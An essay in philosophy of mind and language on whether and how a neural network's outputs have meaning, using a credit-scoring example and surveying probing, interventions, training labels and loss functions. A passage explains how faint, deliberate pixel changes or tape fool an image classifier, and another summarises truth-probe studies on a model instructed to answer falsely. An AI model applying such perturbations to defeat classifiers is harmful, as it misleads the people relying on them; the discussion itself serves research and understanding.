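The objection about error is much more serious for classifiers. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fix what "+" means for Smith, then it stands for a function that gives 28 here, and the answer is correct. Similarly, if the network's responses fix what its outputs mean, an output of 1 means something like "is a person for whom these weights give 1". Such an output could never be false, so a bank checking the network for mistakes would find none.

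The third objection is that a disposition is a fact about what someone *would* answer, while meaning determines what they *should* answer. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) makes a related point about neural networks using the example of someone who is silent in a cemetery. The silence fits a rule of reverence, but the person may have a sore throat and know nothing of the rule. Similarly, "output 1 for defaulters" may describe what a network does without being the standard for judging it.

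Jared Warren, a more careful dispositionalist, counts only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the speaker is clear-headed and nothing interferes. This excludes slips due to drink or exhaustion, and for a network it would exclude errors caused by hardware faults or typing mistakes in the application. But a network whose weights are biased against young people will output 1 for them every time, even when the hardware works properly. Excluding these outputs as abnormal would require already assuming that 1 means "will default".

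### Naturalness, practice and function

David Lewis thought some properties are better candidates for meaning than others because they are more natural, meaning that their instances really resemble one another. Compare "green" with "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Past uses of "green" fit both, but green things are more alike than grue things. Lewis says quus, too, is "worse by a disjunction" than addition. The same applies to "will default or belongs to group G", which lumps reliable young borrowers together with people who do not repay.

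Naturalness is hard to define for mathematical functions, as Boghossian objects. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) suggests a more exact way to prefer one continuation, using symmetry. Suppose a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It may reverse every list, or it may reverse only short lists and leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged. Now require that deleting an item before applying the function gives the same result as deleting it afterwards. If we delete 4 from [2, 4, 3] first, both functions give [3, 2]. If we delete it afterwards, the function that reverses every list gives [3, 4, 2] and then [3, 2], but the other function gives [2, 3] and so fails the requirement.

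A bank could impose its own symmetry, such as a rule that changing only an applicant's age must not change the output. But this would be a further decision by the bank, and a lender who thought age affects repayment would have a reason to reject it.

Lewis's proposal is best at ruling out contrived interpretations. It helps much less in choosing between arrest and conviction, or between wolves and snow, because both members of each pair are reasonably natural. "Default" may also be less natural than it looks, since a bank's definition may be a disjunction, such as missing payments for 90 days or going bankrupt. A critic may also object that if naturalness fixes what words mean, speakers have too little control over meaning.

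Kripke's own response is a sceptical solution. He concedes that no fact about an individual determines what that person means, but people may still say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases. This practice is useful because it helps a shopper who wants five apples avoid grocers who count in bizarre ways. In the bank's case, the reactions of the people who use the output matter. If loan officers, auditors and applicants all treat a young borrower's repayment as proof that the 1 was wrong, they use the 1 to mean "will default".

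A sceptic can ask what makes the community's practice fit one rule rather than another, since the community has also dealt with only finitely many cases. This is a strong objection if the practice is supposed to be the fact that determines meaning. Kripke doesn't claim that it is, but critics argue that he still needs facts about meaning, because a rule for when to say that Jones means addition must also have a definite meaning. The bank's practical difficulty is that people may disagree. Some officers might regard all applicants under 21 as bad risks and never treat a 1 for such an applicant as a mistake.

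Causal and functional theories are meant to rule out rival interpretations by explaining which causes matter, often by appeal to what a mechanism is *for*. Fodor objects that if evolution selected a state for representing flies, it also selected the state for representing anything that always coincided with flies. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that only some descriptions present the state as a solution to a problem the animal faced. By similar reasoning, a credit score would represent default rather than being under 21, because default is the lender's problem.

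### A test for language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument about quus to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare a model's training data to a speaker's finite history of use, and argue that a good score on a fixed benchmark does not establish that the model has learned a rule. In their view, the communal reply helps a model less than it helps a person, because other people continually correct a speaker, while a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments.

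They propose to test abstraction, which means replacing the values in a problem with variables, and recursion, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results. For abstraction, they gave ten models 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model has to use its formula to get the answer, $3,485.

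The models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems in each pair when they answered directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. With numbers on an extended scale, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. A correct formula did not guarantee a correct answer. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 problems, then solved 181 of the matching problems with the original numbers but only 90 on the extended scale.

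To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps.

In another experiment they trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of sums right within that range and none with 21 or 22 digits. When they added information about which digits stand in the same column, but not the rule for carrying, it got 92% right within the range, 73% with 21 or 22 digits, and 34% with 23 or 24. The added information only constrained how the model extended its examples, much as the starting weight for "under 21" determines how a credit network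 treats people missing from its records.

These experiments measure how reliably models apply a rule, and it is harder to infer from them what the models mean. Because the tests are finite, even a perfect score would not answer Kripke's sceptic: a model that added perfectly up to 35 digits might still go wrong at 36. Wrong sums do not show that a model means something other than addition, since people also make mistakes in sums. The failures are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Qwen3 or Llama 3.1. Of the 90 correct sums, only 24 had correct derivations. This result is more relevant to classifiers, because it shows that a system can give the right answer without carrying out the rule by which people judge it.

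### Which indeterminacies matter?

According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine's rival schemes do not significantly affect which sentences count as true. In lending, similarly, an output of 1 might represent that an applicant will default, or that the applicant is a temporal stage of a person who will default. The two are true of exactly the same applications. Even if nothing settles which of them the output represents, no one has been misjudged as a result, and no appeal could depend on the difference.

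Many of the rival properties that Kripke's sceptic could invent are also harmless in practice. For example, "will default or asks to borrow more money than exists" can differ from "will default" only for applications that request more money than exists, and the bank will never receive one.

The rule about people under 21 is different because the two possible meanings of 1 differ for real applicants. If nothing settles whether 1 means "will default" or "will default or is under 21", there is no fact about whether the network was wrong about the 100 young people who would have repaid. They are the only applicants affected by this uncertainty, but they make up just 2% of the total, so they have little effect on the overall accuracy figure.

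Indeterminacy between "will default" and "will default within two years" could affect even more people, and neither candidate is contrived. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have a score of 0.03, and that 30 of them default within two years and another 50 default later. The score is well calibrated for default within two years, but much too low for default at any time, which has a frequency of 0.08. A bank that refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 0.05 should accept these borrowers if it cares about the first two years and refuse them if it cares about the whole loan.

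The bank can make its claim precise by naming the outcome and the period in its letters, but this doesn't settle what the network's internal state represents. The precision also helps someone like Lucie, who needs to know whether "poor risk" refers to the next two years or the next twenty-five to tell what evidence would show that the bank is wrong about her.

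## Can looking inside the network show what its output means?

A bank that cannot tell from past outputs whether 1 means "will default" or "will default within two years" might examine the network itself to find out. This seems to work for some programs. Cappelen and Dever give a few lines of code that test whether a number is prime. For 5009, the program tries every whole number from 2 to 5008 as a divisor, finds none that divides it exactly, and prints "5009 is a prime number". A prime is a number with no such divisor, so they say that the way the program produced the output makes it mean that 5009 is prime.

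SmartCredit's weights contain no such explanation. Cappelen and Dever describe three common reactions. Some people conclude that the outputs of such networks have no content. Others think the outputs represent properties too complicated for any human to express. A third group expects better tools to reveal familiar contents inside the network. Cappelen and Dever reject all three reactions because each group looks for content in the details of the computation.

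They defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's history, surroundings and users. People know what their neighbours are talking about, although nobody can trace the network of a human brain step by step either. Two people whose brains have the same organisation could have beliefs about different things if one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid.

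They compare the search for content inside a network to a search for what makes money valuable. An investigator will not find the value of dollar bills, krone coins or gold doubloons by examining their atoms, the threads in the paper or the ridges on the coins, because that value comes from how people treat these objects.

The banknote analogy works best against the idea that inspection is enough to show what an output means. A forgery could match a real banknote atom for atom and still be a forgery. But a missing watermark can prove that a note is fake. Inspecting a network might similarly rule out some claims about its output, even if it could never establish what the output means.

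The contrast with the prime-number program is also weaker than it looks. Cappelen and Dever note that their explanation assumes that a symbol in the code stands for division. We would still need to explain why the machine's electrical states stand for numbers at all, and Kripke's sceptic would ask why they stand for division rather than a function that differs from it for very large numbers. The program's steps don't fix the meaning of the printed words either. If a programmer accidentally swapped the two messages, the program would print "5009 is not a prime number" after the same calculation. Most people would call that output false rather than true in an unusual code.

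### The case for internal structure

Internalists hold that a system's internal organisation fixes, or at least narrows down, what its states represent. Their best examples come from conscious experience. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, points out that the same string of bits can be an image under one decoding scheme and a piece of music under another. A brain state in which someone sees a red square does not seem to depend on a decoder, since nobody could turn it into an experience of a green triangle by interpreting it differently. According to narrow representationalism, a view Lässig takes from the philosopher David Chalmers, two brains that match molecule for molecule must represent the same things.

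This is a controversial view about conscious brains, and Lässig presents the argument as conditional on it. It does not directly support internalism about a credit score, but it suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test on ordinary networks: the relations among a network's parts are distinctive enough to identify what each part stands for.

Externalism may not hold for every possible language. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever say that the classic arguments for it rely on contingent facts about people, such as their willingness to be corrected by experts. A community that ignored experts and the history of its words might have a language whose meanings depended only on its speakers' internal states. Whether externalism applies to a classifier therefore depends on facts about classifiers and their users.

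### Ten digits without their names

Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, a technique that switches off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each training step. Another 1,000 stayed untrained as a control.

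Lässig shuffled a network's output neurons and then tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the network's connections. Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights. Lässig made a ten-by-ten table of the cosine similarity between every pair of output neurons' weights, which is close to 1 when both neurons weight the 50 signals in similar proportions. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order to get a reference table, then searched all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled network's neurons for the one whose table best matched it.

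This method correctly identified every output neuron in networks trained with dropout, 38% in networks trained the standard way and 12% in untrained networks. Guessing would give 10%. A second method, which trained another network to recognise digits from the tables, identified 75% with dropout, 25% with standard training and 10% with no training.

Further tests make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the set-up. The matching worked well even when the reference came from networks with a different number or size of hidden layers. The second method did much worse when it had only one neuron's similarities to the others instead of the whole table. However, the perfect score comes from only ten test networks, and a method that failed on a quarter of all networks would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten.

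Lässig measures ambiguity as conditional entropy, which is how much uncertainty about what a neuron stands for remains once the table is known. With ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty starts at 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). An accuracy of 100% means that none remains, but an accuracy of 38% guarantees only that the uncertainty falls by at least about 12%, to 2.9 bits or less.

Uncertainty about which of ten digits a neuron stands for is much narrower than uncertainty about what it stands for at all. Suppose someone has a table of the distances between ten unnamed cities. They can use an atlas to work out which is Paris, because only one assignment of names fits the distances. Without an atlas, they could not even tell that the table is about cities. In Lässig's experiment, the five reference networks serve as the atlas, and the digits' names come from the labels that people attached to the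 training images.

A related objection is that the matching method is itself an external decoder, like the one that turns bits into music. Lässig replies that the method discovers a structure already in the networks, which is why it works across different designs. Lässig is right about the structure. But suppose a second laboratory trained its networks on the same images with the labels for 3 and 8 exchanged. The neuron that responds to images of a 3 would have the same relations to its neighbours as in the original networks, and the matching method would find it, but the laboratory would call it the "8" neuron. The connections identify the group of images the neuron responds to, but they don't settle whether it represents the number three, a shape with two open curves or membership of a labelled set of images.

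Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity given a context, which includes the fact that the network classifies digits. A further test suggests that some of this context may also be found in the network. A classifier used the output weights of dropout networks to distinguish those trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy. But the classifier had been trained on networks whose training data people had already identified.

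The method did no better than chance when Lässig used only two output neurons, because the first neuron is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. So if a court's program has one neuron for "guilty" and one for "not guilty", their similarity cannot show which is which. The neurons' relations to the inputs might, but someone would then have to know what the inputs stand for.

The results for standard training are also a problem for strong internalism. The networks with and without dropout recognise digits almost equally well, and people would use them in the same way. If the table of similarities fixed the meaning of the outputs, a "7" from one network would be determinate and a "7" from the other largely indeterminate. It seems more plausible that the two outputs mean the same thing, and that this meaning is easy to read from the weights of only one network.

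Similarities between networks can also arise by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations between their internal states and a property under study. When the team corrected for this, many previously reported similarities between large models disappeared.

### Reading a state and changing it

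Researchers more often study a network's states while it is running, usually by probing. As *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, a probe is a simple function trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The function is usually linear, because a more powerful probe might itself compute the property.

*Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) uses probing to define meaning. Under its definition, a group of neurons *denotes* a property if a second model can predict the property from the group's activity with an accuracy above some threshold. Allen trained a network on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece a player would move, then tested whether a second model could predict from the network's activity which side had the stronger pieces. A linear model was right 77% of the time, only slightly better than always answering "White",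 since White had the advantage in 76% of the positions. A more complex model reached 81%.

The definition also allows one group of neurons to denote many properties at once, as Allen accepts, so it cannot explain how a state could represent one of them in particular. For example, if none of a bank's borrowers are under 21, a probe that reads "will default" from the bank's records will read "will default or is under 21" equally well.

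Even when a probe is accurate, the network may not use the information the probe reads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting how common each word is, and later layers may not use the information at all. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal state and see whether the output changes as expected.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods on a network that counts black shapes in simple images. The network divides each image into patches and stores a list of numbers for each patch at each of its 12 layers. In one experiment, they took an image with a square and a rectangle, for which the network answers 2, and removed the rectangle, so that it answers 1. When they copied the numbers for the square's patch from the middle layers of the first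 run into the second, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the square is the same in both images.

Probes could not accurately read the count from the square's patch in those layers. They could read it with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, but copying the state there no longer affected the answer. When the original image had three shapes, copying one patch raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, so the state influences the count without working like a stored "three". The experiments used artificial images and a single trained network, but they show that the state probes can read and the state that affects the answer can be different.

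A result from November 2026 helps to explain how a probe can go wrong. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the language model Llama-2-7B as it completed sentences of the form "… was born in 19". A linear probe predicts the birth year by giving a weight to each direction in which the model's internal state can vary. For a direction with variance v whose covariance with the birth year is c, the weight is

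w = c / (v + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose the state hardly varies in one direction, with v = 0.000001, and by chance c = 0.00001. With no penalty, the weight is 10. A direction that really matters, with v = 4 and c = 1, gets a weight of only 0.25. If λ/n is 1, the weights become about 0.00001 and 0.2, so the direction that matters dominates.

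To test a probe, Emneby and colleagues took pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They then changed the model's internal state for the first person so that its value along the probe's direction matched the second person's. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for the best penalised probe. But changing the state along its direction left the model's answers as far from the target as making no change, with an error of 13.7. With the penalised probe, the error fell to 7.1. The first probe's better predictions may be partly due to overfitting, because the researchers tested the probes on the same examples they had trained them on. But they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could use every possible input.

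Intervening on a network's internal features can have effects that do not match a probe's label. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the internal states of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer falsely and then removed features that both the probe and the model relied on. Across 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers became no more accurate. The features clearly affect the model's output, but this result fits a tendency to output "True" at least as well as it fits a representation of truth.

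An intervention can show that a network uses a state, but not which of several properties the state represents. Baker and colleagues note that scientists have known for decades which region of the frog's brain controls its attempts to catch prey, but that this has not settled what the region's activity represents. The bank has the same problem. If engineers copy a state from a defaulter's record into the record of a borrower who repaid, and the output changes from 0 to 1, we would expect that change on either reading of 1.

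Functionalists think that a full account of a state's causal role could do better. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that a network's internal state gets its content from its role, as a step in an algorithm does, provided that the network's causal structure matches the algorithm's. But this requires the inputs and the output to have contents already. It might explain what the number 13,483 in the middle of Lucie's calculation represents if 550 means that she is a poor risk, but it cannot explain why 550 means that.

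Whether a network matches an algorithm also depends on which mappings between them researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They found mappings that passed every intervention test for a language task even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some do not. Quine similarly argued that a translator who can adjust the whole dictionary can make rival translations fit.

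Researchers therefore need some idea beforehand of what would count as representing something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that uses theories of content to decide which probes and interventions to run. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that 550 gets its meaning from outside the network, someone would have to look inside it to find out whether Lucie's score came from her late payments or from the fans of French film she follows. Cappelen and Dever say that their theory does not give her a justification for the score.

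### Tape on a stop sign

Researchers can also learn what an output responds to by changing the input. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network classify it differently. Cappelen and Dever mention pieces of coloured tape on an object, a small rotation of a photograph, and pixel changes too faint for people to notice.

A linear classifier can show how such a faint change works. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. The weighted sum is 1, which gives a score of 0.73 for "stop sign". Darkening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 lowers the sum by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, to −1, and the score falls to 0.27. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.02. This is why a network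 can do well on ordinary photographs, including blurred or grainy ones, and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

Such failures are good evidence that the network responds to something other than what people see. But it may still have learned something real, because the structural property S that it detects may reliably occur with stop signs in ordinary photographs, even if people cannot see S. Held-out tests can show whether it does.

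Suppose a photograph of a tree with slightly altered pixels turns on the stop-sign light. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a misclassification assumes that the light represents stop signs. If the light instead represents the property S, and the altered photograph has S, then it is correct.

The network's responses fit both descriptions, as they did with the bank's young applicants, but there are reasons to prefer the first. On the second, the light represents whatever turns it on, so it can never be wrong. The second description would also make meanings very unstable. Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same photographs may classify some new ones differently, so they must respond to different properties. Their lights would then mean different things, and a supplier who retrained a network might change what its output meant without anyone noticing.

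People make similar mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the example of electrical outlets that look like faces. If a part of the brain responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, the disjunction problem would arise again, because that part could represent either faces or anything that is a face or an outlet. Baker and colleagues argue that it represents faces because its task is to help identify other people. Someone who defends the answer "stop sign" needs a similar justification from outside the pattern of responses, such as the training or the purpose of the device.

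Adversarial examples bear more directly on how strongly an output supports a conclusion. A few strips of tape on a sign can keep the light off, so a driver who knows this should not treat an unlit light as strong evidence that there is no sign in places where someone may have tampered with one.

### Contents without a human word

If a network's output did represent something like S, people might have no word for its content. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever argue that this is possible and call such contents alien. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might not fit human categories such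 as "disease" or "violence".

Anyone who attributes an alien content to a network has to show that it does the kind of thing contents normally do, such as distinguish some conditions from others or help to explain and assess what someone does. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because in rocks a cluster of quartz crystals has that meaning. The claim is absurd because the crystals do nothing of this kind.

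They suggest two ways to cope with alien contents. One is bridging, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. People already do this with "ouch", which expresses pain but does not describe it. A listener who treats it as "I am in pain" has changed its content but understood enough to help. Similarly, if a bank found that 80% of borrowers with a certain output default, it could treat the output as a warning of default. But bridging is only as reliable as the correspondence, and the bank would be wrong to tell a customer that the output *means* they will default.

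Integration means adopting the alien content as one's own, for instance by introducing a new word for it, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". People could easily stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but they would learn almost nothing by doing so, just as someone who knows no Greek learns nothing about the *Iliad* by deciding that "iliadic" will mean whatever the poem's first line means. Alternatively, "gloobish" could take on the meaning of the system's output directly, so that it names the feature itself and not the feature's connection with a light. For this, people need to know what relation to the system would give their word the same meaning as its output, which requires an answer to Lucie's second question, about what *makes* the output mean what it does.

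Neither method would help Lucie much. Cappelen and Dever say that credit systems need human contents because banks use them to answer questions that people ask in human terms. If the bank told Lucie that she was "gloobish" and explained only that SmartCredit had detected this feature, she would not know what evidence, such as payslips or tax returns, could prove the bank wrong.

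## Does training give the output its meaning?

If the content of 550 comes from outside SmartCredit's network, an obvious candidate for its source is the network's training. Cappelen and Dever develop this idea from Saul Kripke's account of how names refer, which he gave in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. That account is separate from his later argument about quus.

### Names, samples and chains

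Kripke opposed the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), gives an example that also counts against it. Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she says something false about Obama. Her only belief about him is false, so no description she associates with his name can have picked him out.

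On Kripke's account, a name's reference begins with a baptism, in which someone attaches the name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, who pass the name on to other people. Someone later in this chain can use the name to refer to that person without being able to identify them. Each new user must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

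Kripke treats words such as "gold" in a similar way. He imagines a baptism in which people define gold as the substance shared by all the items in a sample, "or at any rate, by almost all of them". They can then use the word without knowing any chemistry, and they can be wrong about which yellow metals are gold.

SmartCredit does not fit any part of this account. It has never pointed at high risk or described it, and it has no intention to use an expression as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever respond that pointing and intending may just be the human way of doing something more general. They look for a description general enough to cover machines that still includes what matters in the human case. They call this method anthropocentric abstraction.

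Cappelen and Dever propose that training takes the place of baptism. Programmers code each training case as "high risk" or "low risk" and train the network against these codes. In their view, this anchors the output to high risk, because the system scores well when it matches the "high risk" code and badly when it does not. A technician who adjusts a bathroom scale until it gives the right figures for known weights does something similar, and few people would doubt that the dial then shows weight.

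The rule for updating the weights matters as well as the scoring. Cappelen and Dever suggest that inverting this rule should invert what the output represents. If a programming mistake made every adjustment raise the loss, SmartCredit would learn to give "high risk" outputs to the cases coded "low risk", even though the codes and the loss function had not changed.

None of this would persuade Alfred, because Cappelen and Dever assume from the start that a system detects high risk, then search its history for something that corresponds to a baptism. Alfred could accept every fact about the training and reply that it only made the system useful. The proposal is more convincing as an answer to Lucie's second question, about what *makes* 550 mean what it does, for people who already accept that it means something.

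### Three wrong labels and some invented borrowers

Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who goes through a bank's old records and labels the borrowers who defaulted "high risk" and the others "low risk". Among thousands of cases, Pat makes three mistakes, labelling A, B and C "high risk" although they did not default. Has Pat coded the cases for being high risk, or for being high risk *or one of A, B and C*?

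Cappelen and Dever consider two rules for what an output represents. Under a shared-property rule, it represents whatever property the cases with the same label in fact share. Under an intended-property rule, it represents the property the labeller meant to indicate.

Applied strictly, the shared-property rule makes the output represent "high risk or one of A, B and C", since "high risk" alone does not cover all the labelled cases. The disjunction problem then recurs in the training data. Pat's labels would contain no mistakes, and neither would anyone else's, however careless, because the people on any list share at least the property of being on it.

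Kripke's "almost all" suggests a repair, because it allows for a few errors in the sample. If a jeweller's sample of gold contains one lump of pyrite, "gold" still names the metal in the other lumps. By the same standard, three errors in thousands of cases do not change what the label stands for. They need not change the outputs much either. If A, B and C belong to a group of 1,000 similar borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted, Pat's mistakes raise the proportion of "high risk" labels in the group from 10% to 10.3%.

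This repair fails when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose Pat's software treats everyone who moved their loan to another bank as a defaulter, because their payments disappear from the records. If these people make up a quarter of the "high risk" cases, only three quarters of the cases had defaulted, but all of them had stopped paying this bank. The shared-property rule therefore selects having stopped paying this bank. A reliable borrower who is about to move to another bank would then be correctly classified as "high risk".

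Even perfect labels fit many properties. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Someone who points to an echidna to introduce a word for its kind is also pointing to a mammal and to an animal. Training has an advantage over pointing because it includes negative examples. "Has borrowed from this bank" is true of everyone in Pat's files, so it cannot distinguish the "high risk" cases. But if nobody in the files defaulted after the first two years, the labels fit "defaulted" and "defaulted within two years" equally well.

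The intended-property rule easily handles A, B and C, because Pat meant to mark high-risk borrowers and made mistakes. It also handles a harder case, in which the bank has too few records, so Pat invents extra borrowers and labels them using general financial knowledge. Cappelen and Dever say there is no independent fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk. The invented "high risk" cases may have nothing in common except that Pat *thinks* such people would be high risk. But children learn the word "duck" partly from drawings, and the word they learn applies to birds, not to an illustrator's opinions. Pat's invented cases could indicate real risk in the same way.

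Facts about real borrowers may also bear on invented ones more than Cappelen and Dever allow. If Pat invents someone with an income of $20,000 and debts of $60,000, many real people may have the same figures, and the proportion of them who default would show whether Pat's label was reasonable. If Pat is wrong about such people, the system will learn the mistake, and under the intended-property rule some of its outputs about them will be false.

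However, the intended-property rule can assign meaning too easily. If Pat attaches the labels to the wrong files by mistake, the network learns an accidental pattern at best, but the rule still counts its outputs as claims about risk. Pat's intention must also get its content from somewhere, presumably the English words "high risk", and Alfred will say this proves that the meaning came from people all along. In a large project, one team may define the label, another may write the database query that assigns it, and contractors may check the results, all with slightly different properties in mind.

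A compromise would be to accept the intended property only if most of the labels fit it. This gives sensible results for A, B and C and for the scrambled files. It does not help when the labellers disagree, or when nobody has thought about whether "default" includes defaults after two years.

### Assessors' scores and default records

Cappelen and Dever describe SmartCredit's training in two ways. In their first chapter, programmers train it on millions of old cases, each with a human assessor's credit score. In the fifth, Pat's labels record who defaulted. Training on these different labels could tie the output to different properties.

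In the first version, the cases labelled 550 all received that score from an assessor, but the assessors presumably meant to measure creditworthiness. Suppose they habitually marked down self-employed people, who repaid as often as everyone else. SmartCredit would learn to do the same. A low score for a self-employed baker would then be correct if the output represents the score an assessor would give, but false if it represents creditworthiness.

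Default records avoid the assessors' prejudices, but defaulting is not the same as being high risk. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each had a 5% chance of default, and 50 of them defaulted. Pat labels those 50 "high risk" and the other 950 "low risk", although all of them were equally risky when the bank lent them the money. The labels record whether each borrower defaulted, so their names are misleading. Whether the system's output can still represent risk depends on what the loss function rewards.

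### What the loss function rewards

Cappelen and Dever discuss two loss functions. Let N be the number of cases, Lᵢ the system's probability that case i is high risk, and Aᵢ the label, which is 1 for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk". Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − Aᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [Aᵢ ln Lᵢ + (1 − Aᵢ) ln(1 − Lᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss, but Cappelen and Dever point out that the two penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.01 to "high risk" for a case labelled "high risk". The Brier score for that case is about 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. If the probability is 0.001 instead, the Brier score rises by less than 2%, to 0.998, while the log loss rises by half, to 6.9. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the choice of loss function could therefore affect which property the output represents, and illustrate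 this with a case about bitcoin speculators.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, however, both functions reward the same outputs. Take a group of applicants whom the inputs do not distinguish, and suppose that a proportion p of them have the label "high risk". The system has to give them all the same output, q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so this is where the score is lowest. The expected log loss is

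−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the log loss is also lowest at q = p. If 70% of the group have the label "high risk", both functions reward an output of 0.7:

| Output | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

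If the true probability is 0.7, outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 have equally bad expected Brier scores, while 0.9 has a worse expected log loss than 0.5, but 0.7 is the best output on both measures.

This result helps with Pat's misleading labels. Every label was either 0 or 1, but for the 1,000 borrowers with a 5% chance of default, both functions reward an output of about 0.05, the correct risk for each person. A system can therefore learn to estimate risk from records of who defaulted.

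The Brier score and log loss favour different outputs only when the system cannot match the frequency of the labels in every group, because the model is too simple or has too few examples. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, in which 10% and 50% of applicants have the label "high risk", and the model has only two possible settings. The first setting outputs 0.001 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, while the other outputs 0.1 and 0.65. Lower is better on both measures. The first setting has the lower Brier score (0.175 against 0.181), and the second has the lower log loss (0.53 against 0.69). A more flexible model could output 0.1 and 0.5, which is better than either setting on both measures. So if the loss function affects what an output means, it does so mainly because the model or the data are limited.

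Neither formula has a term for default or anything else the label might stand for. If the labels are assessors' judgments, p is the proportion of applicants the assessors judged high risk. If 10% of a group default and a clerk wrongly marks 5% of the others as defaulters, p is 14.5%, and the average loss under both functions is lowest when the output is 0.145. The loss function connects the output to the label, and something else has to connect the label to risk.

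### Copies, conversions and drift

Kripke's chain of speakers also needs a counterpart in machines. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo whose outputs are about ducks because it learned from photographs of ducks. Someone emails the program to Austin. Nobody has trained the copy, but it would be strange if its outputs were no longer about ducks. An externalist can say that they still are because engineers designed the copying process to preserve every weight, which plays the same role as a speaker's intention to preserve reference. A program that had the same weights by chance would have no such history, so on this account its outputs would not be about ducks, even though a birdwatcher could rely on them just as much.

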